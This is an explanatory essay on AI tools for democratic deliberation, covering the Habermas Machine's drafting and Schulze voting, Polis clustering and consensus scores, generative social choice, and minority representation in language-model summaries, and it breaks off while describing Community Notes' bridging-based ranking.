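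## Writing one statement for a divided group

A group statement is meant to express what the members of a group can jointly endorse. Committees and citizens' panels usually have a chair or mediator draft it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) gave this job to a Google DeepMind system they named the Habermas Machine. They tested it on British political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

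Its designers hope to ease what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Most democratic methods secure only two of three goals: political equality (every voice counts the same), participation (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the issue through). A referendum offers equality and participation but little deliberation. Open online forums can offer participation and deliberation, but organised interests may dominate them. A citizens' assembly gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but typically has only 50 to 200 members, according to *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). Good consultation can also be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of America's rules for allocating donor kidneys,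 where public consultation led to a widely praised new rule but the process took 20 years.

### From five opinions to one statement

Each member of a group, usually of five, first spends five minutes writing down their view and their reasons, which the rest of the group doesn't see. A language model then drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions. The researchers had trained the model on the opinions of earlier groups, paired with statements that people in those groups had rated highly.

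A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates from what that member wrote. Unlike the reward models in ordinary preference training, this one keeps each person's preferences separate, and an explicit counting rule combines them.

The counting rule picks a winner from the five predicted rankings. The system repeats this simulated election to produce several statements, which the members read and rank. The same rule then picks a winner from their real rankings, and each member privately writes a critique of it. The system drafts new candidates from the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and holds more simulated elections to choose a set of revised statements. The members rank these too, then say whether they prefer the revised winner or the original one. A round takes about 15 minutes.

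The simulated election seems to matter more than how well the first model writes. Tessler and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that when the researchers tested versions of the system with parts removed, the election did the most to raise endorsement. The specially trained system also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model guided only by a prompt. Models have improved so much since then that this second result may no longer hold.

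### Counting the votes

The rule for counting rankings determines how much influence a minority has. Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age to 16 and two want to keep it at 18. They rank three statements as follows.

| Statement | Three members | Two members |
|---|---|---|
| A: lower the voting age to 16 now | 1st | 3rd |
| B: teach citizenship in every school first, then decide on the age | 2nd | 2nd |
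| C: keep the voting age at 18 | 3rd | 1st |

A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which always elects a statement that beats each of the others head to head, so A wins. (Sometimes the results go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then compares chains of wins, and treats each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win.)

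A rule that protects the worst-off member would choose B, because everyone ranks it second, while two members rank A last and three rank C last. A 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine was tested with a rule of this kind, which its designers called Rawlsian, and with a utilitarian rule that adds up everyone's predicted scores.

Adding up scores makes the result depend on how strongly people feel. If every member gives 0.9 to their favourite statement and 0.2 to their least favourite, A's total is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.1. B wins with 3.5 if everyone gives it 0.7, but loses with 3.0 if everyone gives it 0.6. In the second case, the two supporters of 18 could still get B by exaggerating their dislike of A. Lowering their scores for A from 0.2 to 0 would reduce its total to 2.7. Exaggerating would not help them under a ranking rule, since they already rank A last. Tessler and colleagues give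 this as a drawback of adding up scores, and they also doubt that one person's strength of feeling can be measured against another's.

The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates well, which a language model is likely to produce when it drafts 16 statements on one question. Suppose each of A's three supporters preferred a slightly different version of A. If the system counted only first choices, C would win with two votes. Under the Schulze method, every version of A still beats C by three votes to two.

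But the method guarantees nothing to the two supporters of 18, because three members who agree can always have their first choice, however much the other two dislike it. The minority's protection has to come from the drafting and the critiques. The three might prefer a version of A that acknowledges the worry about maturity, but they can choose it only if the system writes it. The 2024 system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to vary its candidates. This is a weakness because models tend to return to the same few arguments, and a better counting rule would not fix it.

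The predicted rankings can also be wrong. If the reward model wrongly predicted the ranking C, B, A for one of the three supporters of 16, C would win the simulated election by three votes to two. Members cast their own votes afterwards, but only on the statements the system shows them, so a wrong prediction could prevent them from seeing a good statement. Tessler and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest showing members the predicted rankings during the discussion so they can correct mistakes, or having the system ask a question when a prediction is uncertain. Both remedies depend on members taking the time to respond.

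### What the experiments found

The research involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the experiment does not show how the machine compares with a professional.

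A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. It found no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions, or in whether they included the minority view. The paper's abstract says that people rated the machine's statements as more "unbiased", but judging by the panel's ratings, this seems to mean only that the statements sounded less like the writer's own opinion.

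The critiques improved the statements. In three further experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements generated with and without those critiques. People still preferred the ones generated with them.

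Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share of the group from the larger camp's, so a group split 3–2 scores 20 and one split 4–1 scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, roughly as if one person in every fifth group had moved to the larger camp. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

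In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and their groups ended up as divided as before. If the others' reasons alone had changed people's minds in the mediated groups, reading those reasons in the original should have changed some minds too. The group statement may have put the same reasons more clearly, or it may have influenced people by telling them what "we" believe, so that they agreed more than their reasons warranted. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect probably comes from this kind of mediation rather than from AI specifically.

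Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority camp grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority camp in 20% to 26%. If people had switched sides at random, the minority would instead have grown more often, because the majority has more members who can leave it.

### The representative sample

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, small groups used the Habermas Machine to discuss the same nine questions. People endorsed the statements about as strongly as in the earlier experiments, and the groups again became less divided. On five questions, opinion across the whole assembly shifted in one direction.

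| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is firm for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change at all.

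When separate groups all move the same way, either they have found the same good reasons or the system they share has pushed them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. The shift on national pride also makes a simple left-wing bias less likely. But they checked only which side a statement leaned towards. If the machine had given every group the same two or three arguments about prisons, its statements could have leaned to neither side and still moved everyone in the same direction. Comparison groups that discussed the questions without AI would have helped to settle this, but the assembly had none.

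### Measuring a minority's weight

The paper's most encouraging result for pluralism is that critiques gave minorities extra weight. To measure this, the researchers represented each text's meaning as numbers. For each question they drew a line between a plain "no" and a plain "yes", and found where each opinion and each group statement fell along it. In simplified form, they then estimated the weight $w$ in

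$$g = w\,\bar x_{\text{min}} + (1-w)\,\bar x_{\text{maj}},$$

where $g$ is the statement's position and $\bar x_{\text{min}}$ and $\bar x_{\text{maj}}$ are the average positions of the minority's and the majority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements gave them a weight of 0.29, exactly their share, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. If the minority's opinions sit at 0 and the majority's at 1, revision moved the typical statement from 0.71 to 0.64.

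A statement can move towards the middle by including the minority's reasons or by becoming vaguer. "Lower the voting age to 16, though some of us doubt that people of that age know enough" would move it, and so might "young people deserve a greater say in politics". The measure does not distinguish between the two. It is also imprecise, because a text's position on the line accounts for only 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed, and it misses views that lie off the line. A member who wanted a referendum before any change would count as leaning towards yes or no, and the statement could drop the referendum without changing the score.

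### People who never meet

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that "deliberation" is the wrong word for this process because group members never speak to one another. He thinks disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what their opponents value. He also points out that the researchers measured agreement but not whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that people who only write opinions and rank texts never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it.

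The designers reply that people may be more honest in private, when no one in the group can judge them, and that a confident speaker cannot dominate. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never said they had felt unwanted pressure. Tessler and colleagues concede that a system like this may struggle to build trust and empathy, but they consider it an open question whether a good proposal needs them. They also ask critics to consider how face-to-face meetings disadvantage people who are left out of them.

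Enríquez and colleagues defend online deliberation on similar grounds. They argue that in-person meetings cannot include a whole population, and that well-designed online discussions can achieve comparable results while making a speaker's status matter less. Their argument only partly supports the Habermas Machine, because the platforms they favour mostly let people see or answer one another's contributions. They also distinguish AI that discovers agreement among positions people have already stated from AI that generates statements of agreement, as the Habermas Machine does, and warn that the second kind "risks substituting" for human deliberation.

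This criticism remains, and it is most serious for people who care about toleration. The experiments show that people can endorse a common text, but not whether someone who wants to keep the voting age at 18 became more willing to let someone campaigning to lower it to 16 speak at the local school. The comparison with unmediated groups does not help answer this, because those groups read one another's opinions without discussing them. An experiment that compared the machine with live discussion and measured toleration in both would help.

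### Agreement as the aim

Habermas rejected the association. *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, relays his complaints that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion. DeepMind answered that it did not intend to use the name for any project or service in future, though the designers' 2026 paper still uses it.

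Palomo Hernández explains the misunderstanding. In Habermas's later work, people who argue must be open to agreement, but the discussion can succeed without it, and any result must stay open to challenge. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, always ends with a statement. Members can rate every statement poorly, but they can never reject them all and declare their positions irreconcilable.

The designers answer that by "common ground" they mean something weaker than consensus. It consists of claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe them. They say a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which might set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. On this account, the machine only makes proposals, which people are free to reject.

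The algorithm would select an honest account of the group's disagreement if members ranked it first. But the researchers trained the reward model to predict how much each person would agree with a statement, and they tested the system by how strongly people endorsed its statements. They have not tested a version that assesses whether a statement describes the disagreement accurately. Until someone does, the criticism still applies to the system as built, though the reply shows that the system could have a different aim.

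### Keeping politics in

Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine narrows politics before participants write anything. The researchers wrote 175 example questions, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. One of the examples was whether people should read horoscopes, but Palomo Hernández notes that none were about regulating large technology companies. The procedure also treats citizens as separate individuals and gives no role to parties, unions or campaign groups. Mouffe would see this as a way of setting conflict aside.

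Palomo Hernández largely answers the complaint about questions by conceding that groups could use the system on topics they chose themselves. The absence of organised groups is harder to remedy. Tessler and colleagues suggest that parties could one day use AI mediation to negotiate the wording of a law, and they cite Mouffe in support of statements that highlight legitimate differences. But they admit they do not know whether people would take part in good faith if a real decision depended on the result. The system relies on people being sincere, and a campaign could tell its supporters what to write.

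Sætra also warns that people who think of the machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically. A study of AI systems that facilitate group discussions gives this worry some support. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found that participants trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the facilitators steered the outcome, so trust in a mediator is poor evidence that it is fair. Participants also gave inclusivity as their main reason for preferring AI facilitators, although participation had not become more equal.

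Enríquez and colleagues would limit the damage by keeping language models away from formal decisions and using them to inform public debate. They want AI moderators to keep discussion civil "without suppressing substantive disagreement", and they propose judging systems by the quality of deliberation rather than by user satisfaction. These principles are sensible, but Enríquez and colleagues do not say who should choose the question, write the instructions or run the system, and neither do Tessler and colleagues.

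### From five people to a thousand

The experiments used groups of up to five, which a human mediator can handle. The system would be more useful in much larger groups, but its designers warn that maximising endorsement among a thousand people may produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The more views a statement has to satisfy, the fewer definite claims it can make. It also becomes harder to check, because nobody can easily compare it with a thousand opinions to see whether the model invented any of the views in it.

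Tessler and colleagues propose building the statement in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check their table's statement against its members' ten opinions, and each later statement against the ten statements it was based on.

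However, layers can distort how much support a view appears to have. Suppose a bare majority decides at every level. Six people can then decide the result at a table, six tables can decide it for a cluster, and six clusters can decide it for the whole group, so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 residents could defeat the other 784 if they sat at the right tables. (The boundaries of electoral districts can have the same effect.) Random seating makes this very unlikely, but it scatters minorities. If 30% of the residents want to keep the voting age at 18, they will hold a majority at only about five of the 100 tables and almost certainly in none of the clusters, so their view could disappear by the second layer.

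The real system would probably do better than this, because it blends opinions instead of simply adopting the majority's. If each statement gave the minority a weight equal to its share, the 30% would keep their influence through every layer. But the evidence for that weighting comes from groups of five, and Tessler and colleagues call for tests of the layered version without reporting any. Enríquez and colleagues are optimistic about cost, since adding a participant requires more computing but no more facilitators, though they describe preserving minority views at this scale as a "non-trivial" demand. Time is another limit, as *Habermolt* points out, because everyone still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

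### A statement with a recorded dissent

When appeal court judges disagree, many courts publish the dissenting judges' reasons with the majority's judgment. A group could do the same. In the voting age example, it would publish statement A, record that three members supported it and two did not, and let the two explain in their own words that they doubt most 16-year-olds are ready to judge a government's record.

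A minister would learn more from this than from B alone, which would show her that five people want citizenship lessons but not that they disagree about the voting age. The choice of counting rule would also matter less, since the losing side would appear in the result under either rule. And the majority would have less reason to make its own statement vague to accommodate people who would rather speak for themselves.

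The Habermas Machine already has members write critiques of the first winning statement, but at present it uses them only to produce a revision that more people will endorse. It could also ask each member whether the final statement meets their objection, and let those who say no approve a short dissent that gives the number of people behind it. The system would have to ask everyone separately whether they agree with the statement and whether the document as a whole is a fair account of the group. Someone who disagrees with the statement but considers the document fair comes close to toleration in Forst's sense.

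Members who know they can always publish an objection may put less effort into finding a compromise, and sometimes a compromise such as B is better than either side's first choice. In a group of five, the others may also guess who wrote an anonymous dissent. To learn how serious these problems are, researchers could randomly assign some groups to produce a single statement and others to produce a statement with dissents. They could then test whether outsiders can say what divided each group, and whether members would defend their opponents' right to campaign.

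In the layered version, each table could send up its dissents with its statement, so that the 30% who want to keep the voting age at 18 would still be visible at the top. A hundred tables might send up more than a hundred dissents. Many would make the same point in different words and a few would make a unique point, so a person or system would have to group them without losing the rare ones.

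## Mapping and summarising thousands of opinions

Public bodies often receive more responses to a consultation than their staff can read carefully, and Enríquez and colleagues note that much of the material is repetitive. Organisers can have participants vote on one another's short statements and use software to find patterns in the votes, or they can have a language model read every response and write a summary. Voting shows how much support each statement has but reduces an opinion to yes or no. A written summary can include people's reasons, though the model may omit them.

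### How Polis turns votes into a map

Polis, an open-source platform from 2012, is the best-known system built on voting. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, explains how it works and analyses data from 119 Polis conversations. The organiser writes opening statements, typically about 23, such as "People who pay tax at 16 should be able to vote at 16". Participants see one statement at a time and choose to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. This makes quarrels difficult, but also means nobody has to answer an objection.

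The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Many cells are empty because few people vote on every statement. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, explains that Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1, a statement that 70% of voters agreed with and 30% disagreed with has an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so Polis treats someone who never saw it as mildly in favour of it.

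A table of votes on 100 statements has too many dimensions to draw as a map, so Polis reduces it to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. Grossi points out that the technique was not designed for yes-or-no data. Each participant becomes a point on the map, close to people who voted in similar ways. Polis then divides the points into two to five clusters. It places a centre for each cluster, assigns every person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

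### Support from every cluster

Polis uses the clusters to look for statements with "group-informed consensus", which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines as high estimated approval both inside and outside any given group. The score multiplies together the rate of agreement in each cluster. If $A_g$ of the $S_g$ votes in cluster $g$ are agreements, then

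$$C=\prod_g \frac{A_g+1}{S_g+2}.$$

The added 1 and 2 keep the rate from being 0 or 1 when only a few people have voted. Suppose 1,000 residents all vote on two statements, and Polis finds a cluster of 800 people and another of 200.

| Statement | Cluster of 800 | Cluster of 200 | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the voting age to 16 now | 85% | 10% | 70% | 0.09 |
| Make citizenship lessons compulsory for every child | 68% | 58% | 66% | 0.39 |

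Lowering the voting age would rank above the other statement in a simple vote count, but it scores far worse here because the smaller cluster rejects it.

A minority gets this protection only if the software recognises it as a cluster. Suppose the cluster of 800 includes 100 parents who teach their children at home, and only four of them want compulsory lessons. If Polis separated these parents into a third cluster, the score for compulsory lessons would fall from 0.39 to 0.02, although nobody had changed their vote. (An extra cluster always lowers the score somewhat, because it adds another number below 1 to the product. If the parents had agreed at the same rate as the rest of their cluster, the score would have fallen only to 0.27.)

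The number of clusters Polis reports depends partly on the order in which people voted, because the software redraws its map as votes come in and starts each new map from the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the clusters from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations and rose in 33 of those. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct. But Polis reported only two clusters in three-quarters of conversations, and organisers and journalists often present the number of clusters as a discovery about the public. If they report that a town has two camps on the voting age, running the analysis again might show a third.

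### Which statements people see

In conversations with many statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of them, so it matters which ones Polis shows. The software picks the next statement at random but gives some more weight than others. Part of the weight is the square of $(A+1)/(S+2)$, where $A$ is the number of agreements among $S$ responses. This fraction is 11/12 if the first ten voters all agreed with a statement and 1/12 if they all disagreed. After squaring, the popular statement has 121 times the weight of the unpopular one, other things being equal.

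Other parts of the formula favour new statements and those that separate the clusters, which gives some unpopular opinions another chance to be seen. Passes count against a statement, so a few early voters who don't understand it can make it hard for others to find. Gelauff also discovered that a bug had disabled this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026, so every statement had the same weight. Comparing conversations before and during that period could show how much the weighting disadvantages unpopular views, but nobody has done this yet.

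Organisers also filter statements. In conversations with many statements, they rejected about 45% of participants' submissions, and Polis does not tell people whether the organiser accepted theirs. Rejected statements with at least ten votes had not met significantly more disagreement than others, but they had drawn more passes. This suggests that organisers were mostly removing unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones. However, the comparison covers only 1,212 of many thousands of rejected statements, because organisers rejected most before many people had voted on them.

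### Polis in public decisions

The most cited public use of Polis is a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on how to regulate Uber, run through a platform called vTaiwan. (Gelauff dates it to 2018, the year of a well-known paper about it.) In 2016, the government created a new category of taxi that passengers book through an app. These taxis need not be yellow, but their drivers must have a professional licence and cannot undercut the ordinary metered fare. Both sides got something they wanted. The outcome cannot be credited to Polis alone, because the process also used other methods.

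Austria used Polis in 2022 to connect a national climate assembly with the wider public. Five Polis conversations involving more than 5,000 people ran alongside the assembly's six weekends and supplied material for its discussions. Polis collects opinions from many people but doesn't let them talk to each other, so it makes sense to pair it with an assembly, where a smaller group can.

A Polis map describes the people who took part, who are usually self-selected. The largest conversation in Gelauff's data had 33,547 participants, but they were early supporters of Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement that was asking what it should stand for. Adding more supporters would not have made the map representative of German opinion. Organisers can avoid this problem by recruiting a representative sample, as Anthropic did when it used Polis with about 1,000 Americans to draft principles for a language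 model.

### A statement for every large group

Polis can only select from statements that people have submitted, and its 140-character limit seldom leaves room for a reason. In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes the statements instead. People answer open questions, and the system produces a short list of statements, each expressing a whole viewpoint and representing an equal share of the participants. If 1,000 residents take part and the list has five statements, each represents 200 people.

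The language model predicts how well a statement would represent a particular person, and drafts statements that everyone in a given group would rate highly. The procedure looks for a group of 200 residents and a statement that maximises the satisfaction of the group's least satisfied member. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 200 people aside, and searches again among the remaining 800, continuing in this way until it has five statements.

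Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure ignores no group that is large enough to deserve a statement and united enough to share one. Let $n$ be the number of people, $k$ the number of statements, $u_i(\alpha)$ how well statement $\alpha$ represents person $i$, and $\omega(i)$ the listed statement that represents person $i$. Then there is no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and threshold $\theta$ for which

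$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta\ \text{ and }\ u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\ \text{ for every } i\in S.$$

Here $\alpha$ can be any possible statement, including one nobody has written. Suppose 200 residents would all give at least 5 out of 6 to a statement that 16-year-olds should vote in local elections before they vote in national ones. The list would break the guarantee if each of those residents were assigned a statement they rated below 5.

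The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it holds if just one of the 200 has a statement they would rate at least 5, since the other 199 are then too few to make a claim. Like the similar rule for choosing positions in a chatbot's answer, it doesn't cover a small group, such as 50 residents who favour 17. The proof also assumes that the language model predicts and writes perfectly. In practice, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, though it put pairs of ratings in the right order 87% of the time.

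To test the method, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans about abortion and had the system write five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of these people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two levels of the scale, and only one chose a level below "well".

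GPT-4o did almost as well without the procedure. When the researchers simply gave it all the responses and asked for five statements, 78 people chose the top two levels, six fewer than with the procedure, and that difference could be chance. The researchers also used each list to look for groups that the other had neglected. A group counted as neglected if all its members rated one statement from the other list at or above a certain level and their own statements below it. The largest such group had five people for the procedure's list and nine for the simple list. A group of 20 would have broken the guarantee, so both lists passed, but the test considered only five alternative statements for each. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which participants also vote on one another's statements and the organisers adopt the list only if those votes reveal no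 neglected group.

In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extend the method so that organisers can limit the total length of the list and the guarantee weakens gradually if the language model makes mistakes. They also want each opinion to get space in proportion to its support. If nine people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, their rule gives the majority 90% of the words. They call a list with two statements of equal length "highly misleading", even though it would represent everyone.

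Maximum equal approval would treat the two sides equally, so the two standards conflict. An official who wants to know how opinion divides needs the proportions, but one who wants to understand the objection needs more than the ten words the dissenter would get in a list of 100. Printing the number of supporters beside statements of similar length would meet both needs.

### What written summaries leave out

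An official may prefer to skip the voting and the lists and ask a language model for a summary. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well such summaries represent people. They collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. Five models summarised sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on one question, then rated a summary for how well it represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

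The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. On ratings held back from training, its predictions correlated at about 0.48 with people's actual ratings. This was better than any general-purpose model they tried, but individual predictions could still be far off. They then used DeliberationJudge to score summaries by 18 models. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100 opinions.

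To study minority views, Zhu, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on the Trump administration's tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. When the models summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question, every model represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The larger gap is similar to the difference between the best and worst models on this measure.

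A further test used software to pick out unusual opinions on all ten original questions. These scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while randomly chosen opinions scored only 0.001 lower, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. It has several possible causes. Someone may wrongly believe that few people agree with them, and an unusual opinion may be off topic. People with rare views may also feel poorly represented by a summary that mentions those views, because it gives most of its space to others. If 5% of respondents favour 17, even a fair summary of moderate length will probably satisfy them less than it satisfies supporters of 16.

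A score for each respondent cannot show whether the model left out a view or mentioned it briefly. Officials could test for omissions by planting a few well-argued but rare responses among the real ones and checking whether the summary mentions them. They would need to repeat the test, because a model may include a rare view in one summary and omit it from the next.

### Does the order of comments matter?

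When someone speaks in a debate can affect whether a summary includes them. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers measured how closely it matched the original speech. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Summaries by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured speakers near the end and left out many in the middle. Speaking order had the least effect on GPT-5's summaries.

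Breaking the task into steps helped, but telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not. In the best version, the model summarised each speech separately under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined the material from all the speeches under each heading and wrote the final summary from that. The researchers' statistical model implies that Claude Sonnet 4's ordinary summaries scored about 0.46 for the first speaker and 0.17 for one in the middle. With the stepwise method, the figures were about 0.38 and 0.26, so the gap narrowed partly because the first speaker's score fell. The method did not remove other inequalities that Cunningham and colleagues found, including better representation of left-of-centre parties and worse representation of people who spoke languages other than English.

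If officials sort responses before summarising them, the order could bias the summary against a social group. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, found that when they sorted texts by the writers' dialect, summaries favoured whichever group came first. Shuffling the texts produced the smallest gap between groups and did not make the summaries worse.

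Zhu, Yang and colleagues list sensitivity to order among their findings, but their own test of two models with up to 1,000 comments found no consistent effect. Parliamentary speeches are long, and the European study required the summary to connect each point with the right speaker. Short comments from the public repeat one another, so a model that overlooks one comment supporting votes at 16 will soon process another. If only three people favour 17, the model may leave that view out altogether. A test that averages over all the comments at each position in the order could easily fail to detect this. Shuffling takes almost no effort, so officials have little reason not to shuffle the responses, summarise them several times and look for views that appear in only some of the summaries.

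### Categories that people did not choose

A summary can include a wide range of views and still sort them under headings that do not fit. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) uses the term "ontological flattening" for this problem, in which a system turns a contested idea into a fixed category, measure or counting rule that looks neutral and that the people affected cannot easily challenge. In one example, participants in a project on public spaces suggested 634 concepts. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, such as safety and comfort, and training then reduced people's judgements to a majority choice between two images. In another project, a model was used to rate how inclusive streets were from photographs, although residents had linked inclusiveness to acceptance and belonging, which a photograph can hardly show.

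Suppose officials have a model sort responses about the voting age into three groups, for 16, 17 and 18, and list a dozen reasons for each. One resident wrote that people should get the vote when they leave school, whatever their age. The model puts her response in the group for 16 because many of her reasons match those given there. The summary is varied and may report every reason accurately, but it counts her as supporting a position she does not hold. On Polis, she could add her own statement if the organiser accepted it. But if she thought someone else's statement addressed the wrong question, she could only pass, which would make other participants less likely to see that statement.

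Mushkani accepts that every summary needs some categories. He considers simplification legitimate if its scope is limited, its rationale is recorded, dissent is preserved, and the people affected can seek changes. Some of his proposed remedies would do more than others to help a resident whose view fits none of the categories.

Reporting the full distribution of views is the easiest remedy. A minister learns more from "60% for 16, 35% for 18 and 5% for 17" than from "most respondents supported the change". But she could mistake the figures for a poll, when they cover only people who chose to reply. More exact percentages also don't help someone whose view was put in the wrong category.

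Reporting abstentions can reveal that a question is badly framed, but only if people can say why they abstained. Polis labels its abstain button "Pass / Unsure", which combines doubt, indifference and objection to the question. Mushkani describes a similar problem in a test of models that classify city scenes, where people and models used "not applicable" differently. A consultation could offer a separate option, "None of these describes my view", with space for an explanation.

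Minority reports would preserve rare views in a consultation, as a recorded dissent does in a group statement. They are probably the best remedy for the gap that Zhu, Yang and colleagues measured, because rare views would have their own space. Here too, the people who hold a view should approve the wording. Someone still has to decide which views get a report. Requiring a minimum number of supporters would exclude the rarest views, while choosing by quality would give officials a lot of discretion. Officials could limit that discretion by also printing a random selection of the unusual responses word for word. Mushkani recommends minority reports only where they are safe, presumably because readers might identify the members of a very small group.

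Only a right to revise the categories would fully solve the resident's problem. Officials could publish draft headings, show each respondent where the model had filed their response, and invite objections. If the objections were convincing, officials would add a heading for voting on leaving school, have the model sort all the responses again, and publish how the totals had changed. Language models make this far more practical than when staff had to reread every response themselves.

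However, few respondents may check, just as few *Habermolt* users corrected their agents. An organised campaign could also demand headings that make its position look stronger. Officials should therefore have to answer objections publicly, but not to accept them all. Mushkani would go further in some cases and let participants pause or veto a release. That is easier to justify for a map that labels their neighbourhood than for a summary of a national debate, where no group of respondents can speak for everyone affected.

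The evidence for these remedies is thin. Mushkani draws on 11 expert interviews and three of his own related projects, all about cities and images, and says that nobody has yet validated his framework. A government could test the most demanding remedy by giving two groups of officials the same responses, sorted under fixed headings for one group and under headings that respondents had revised for the other. If the second group understood the objections better or recommended something different, the extra work would be easier to defend.

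## Ranking content by agreement across opposing groups

Consultation summaries mostly reach officials, while the public more often encounters political arguments in social media feeds, where a platform's ranking determines what people see. Ranking by total approval favours the larger group, and ranking by clicks and replies tends to favour divisive content. Bridging-based ranking favours content approved by people who usually disagree with each other, as Polis's cross-group score does for statements in a consultation.

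The largest system of this kind is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, the public sees a note only if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful. The post stays up either way. X began piloting the system in January 2021. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems. It also cites research in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

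### How a note gets its score

X does not need to ask volunteers about their politics. Its software places every rater and every note on a line, using only the ratings. People who rate notes alike end up close together, and in practice the line runs roughly from left to right. The software predicts the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n,$$

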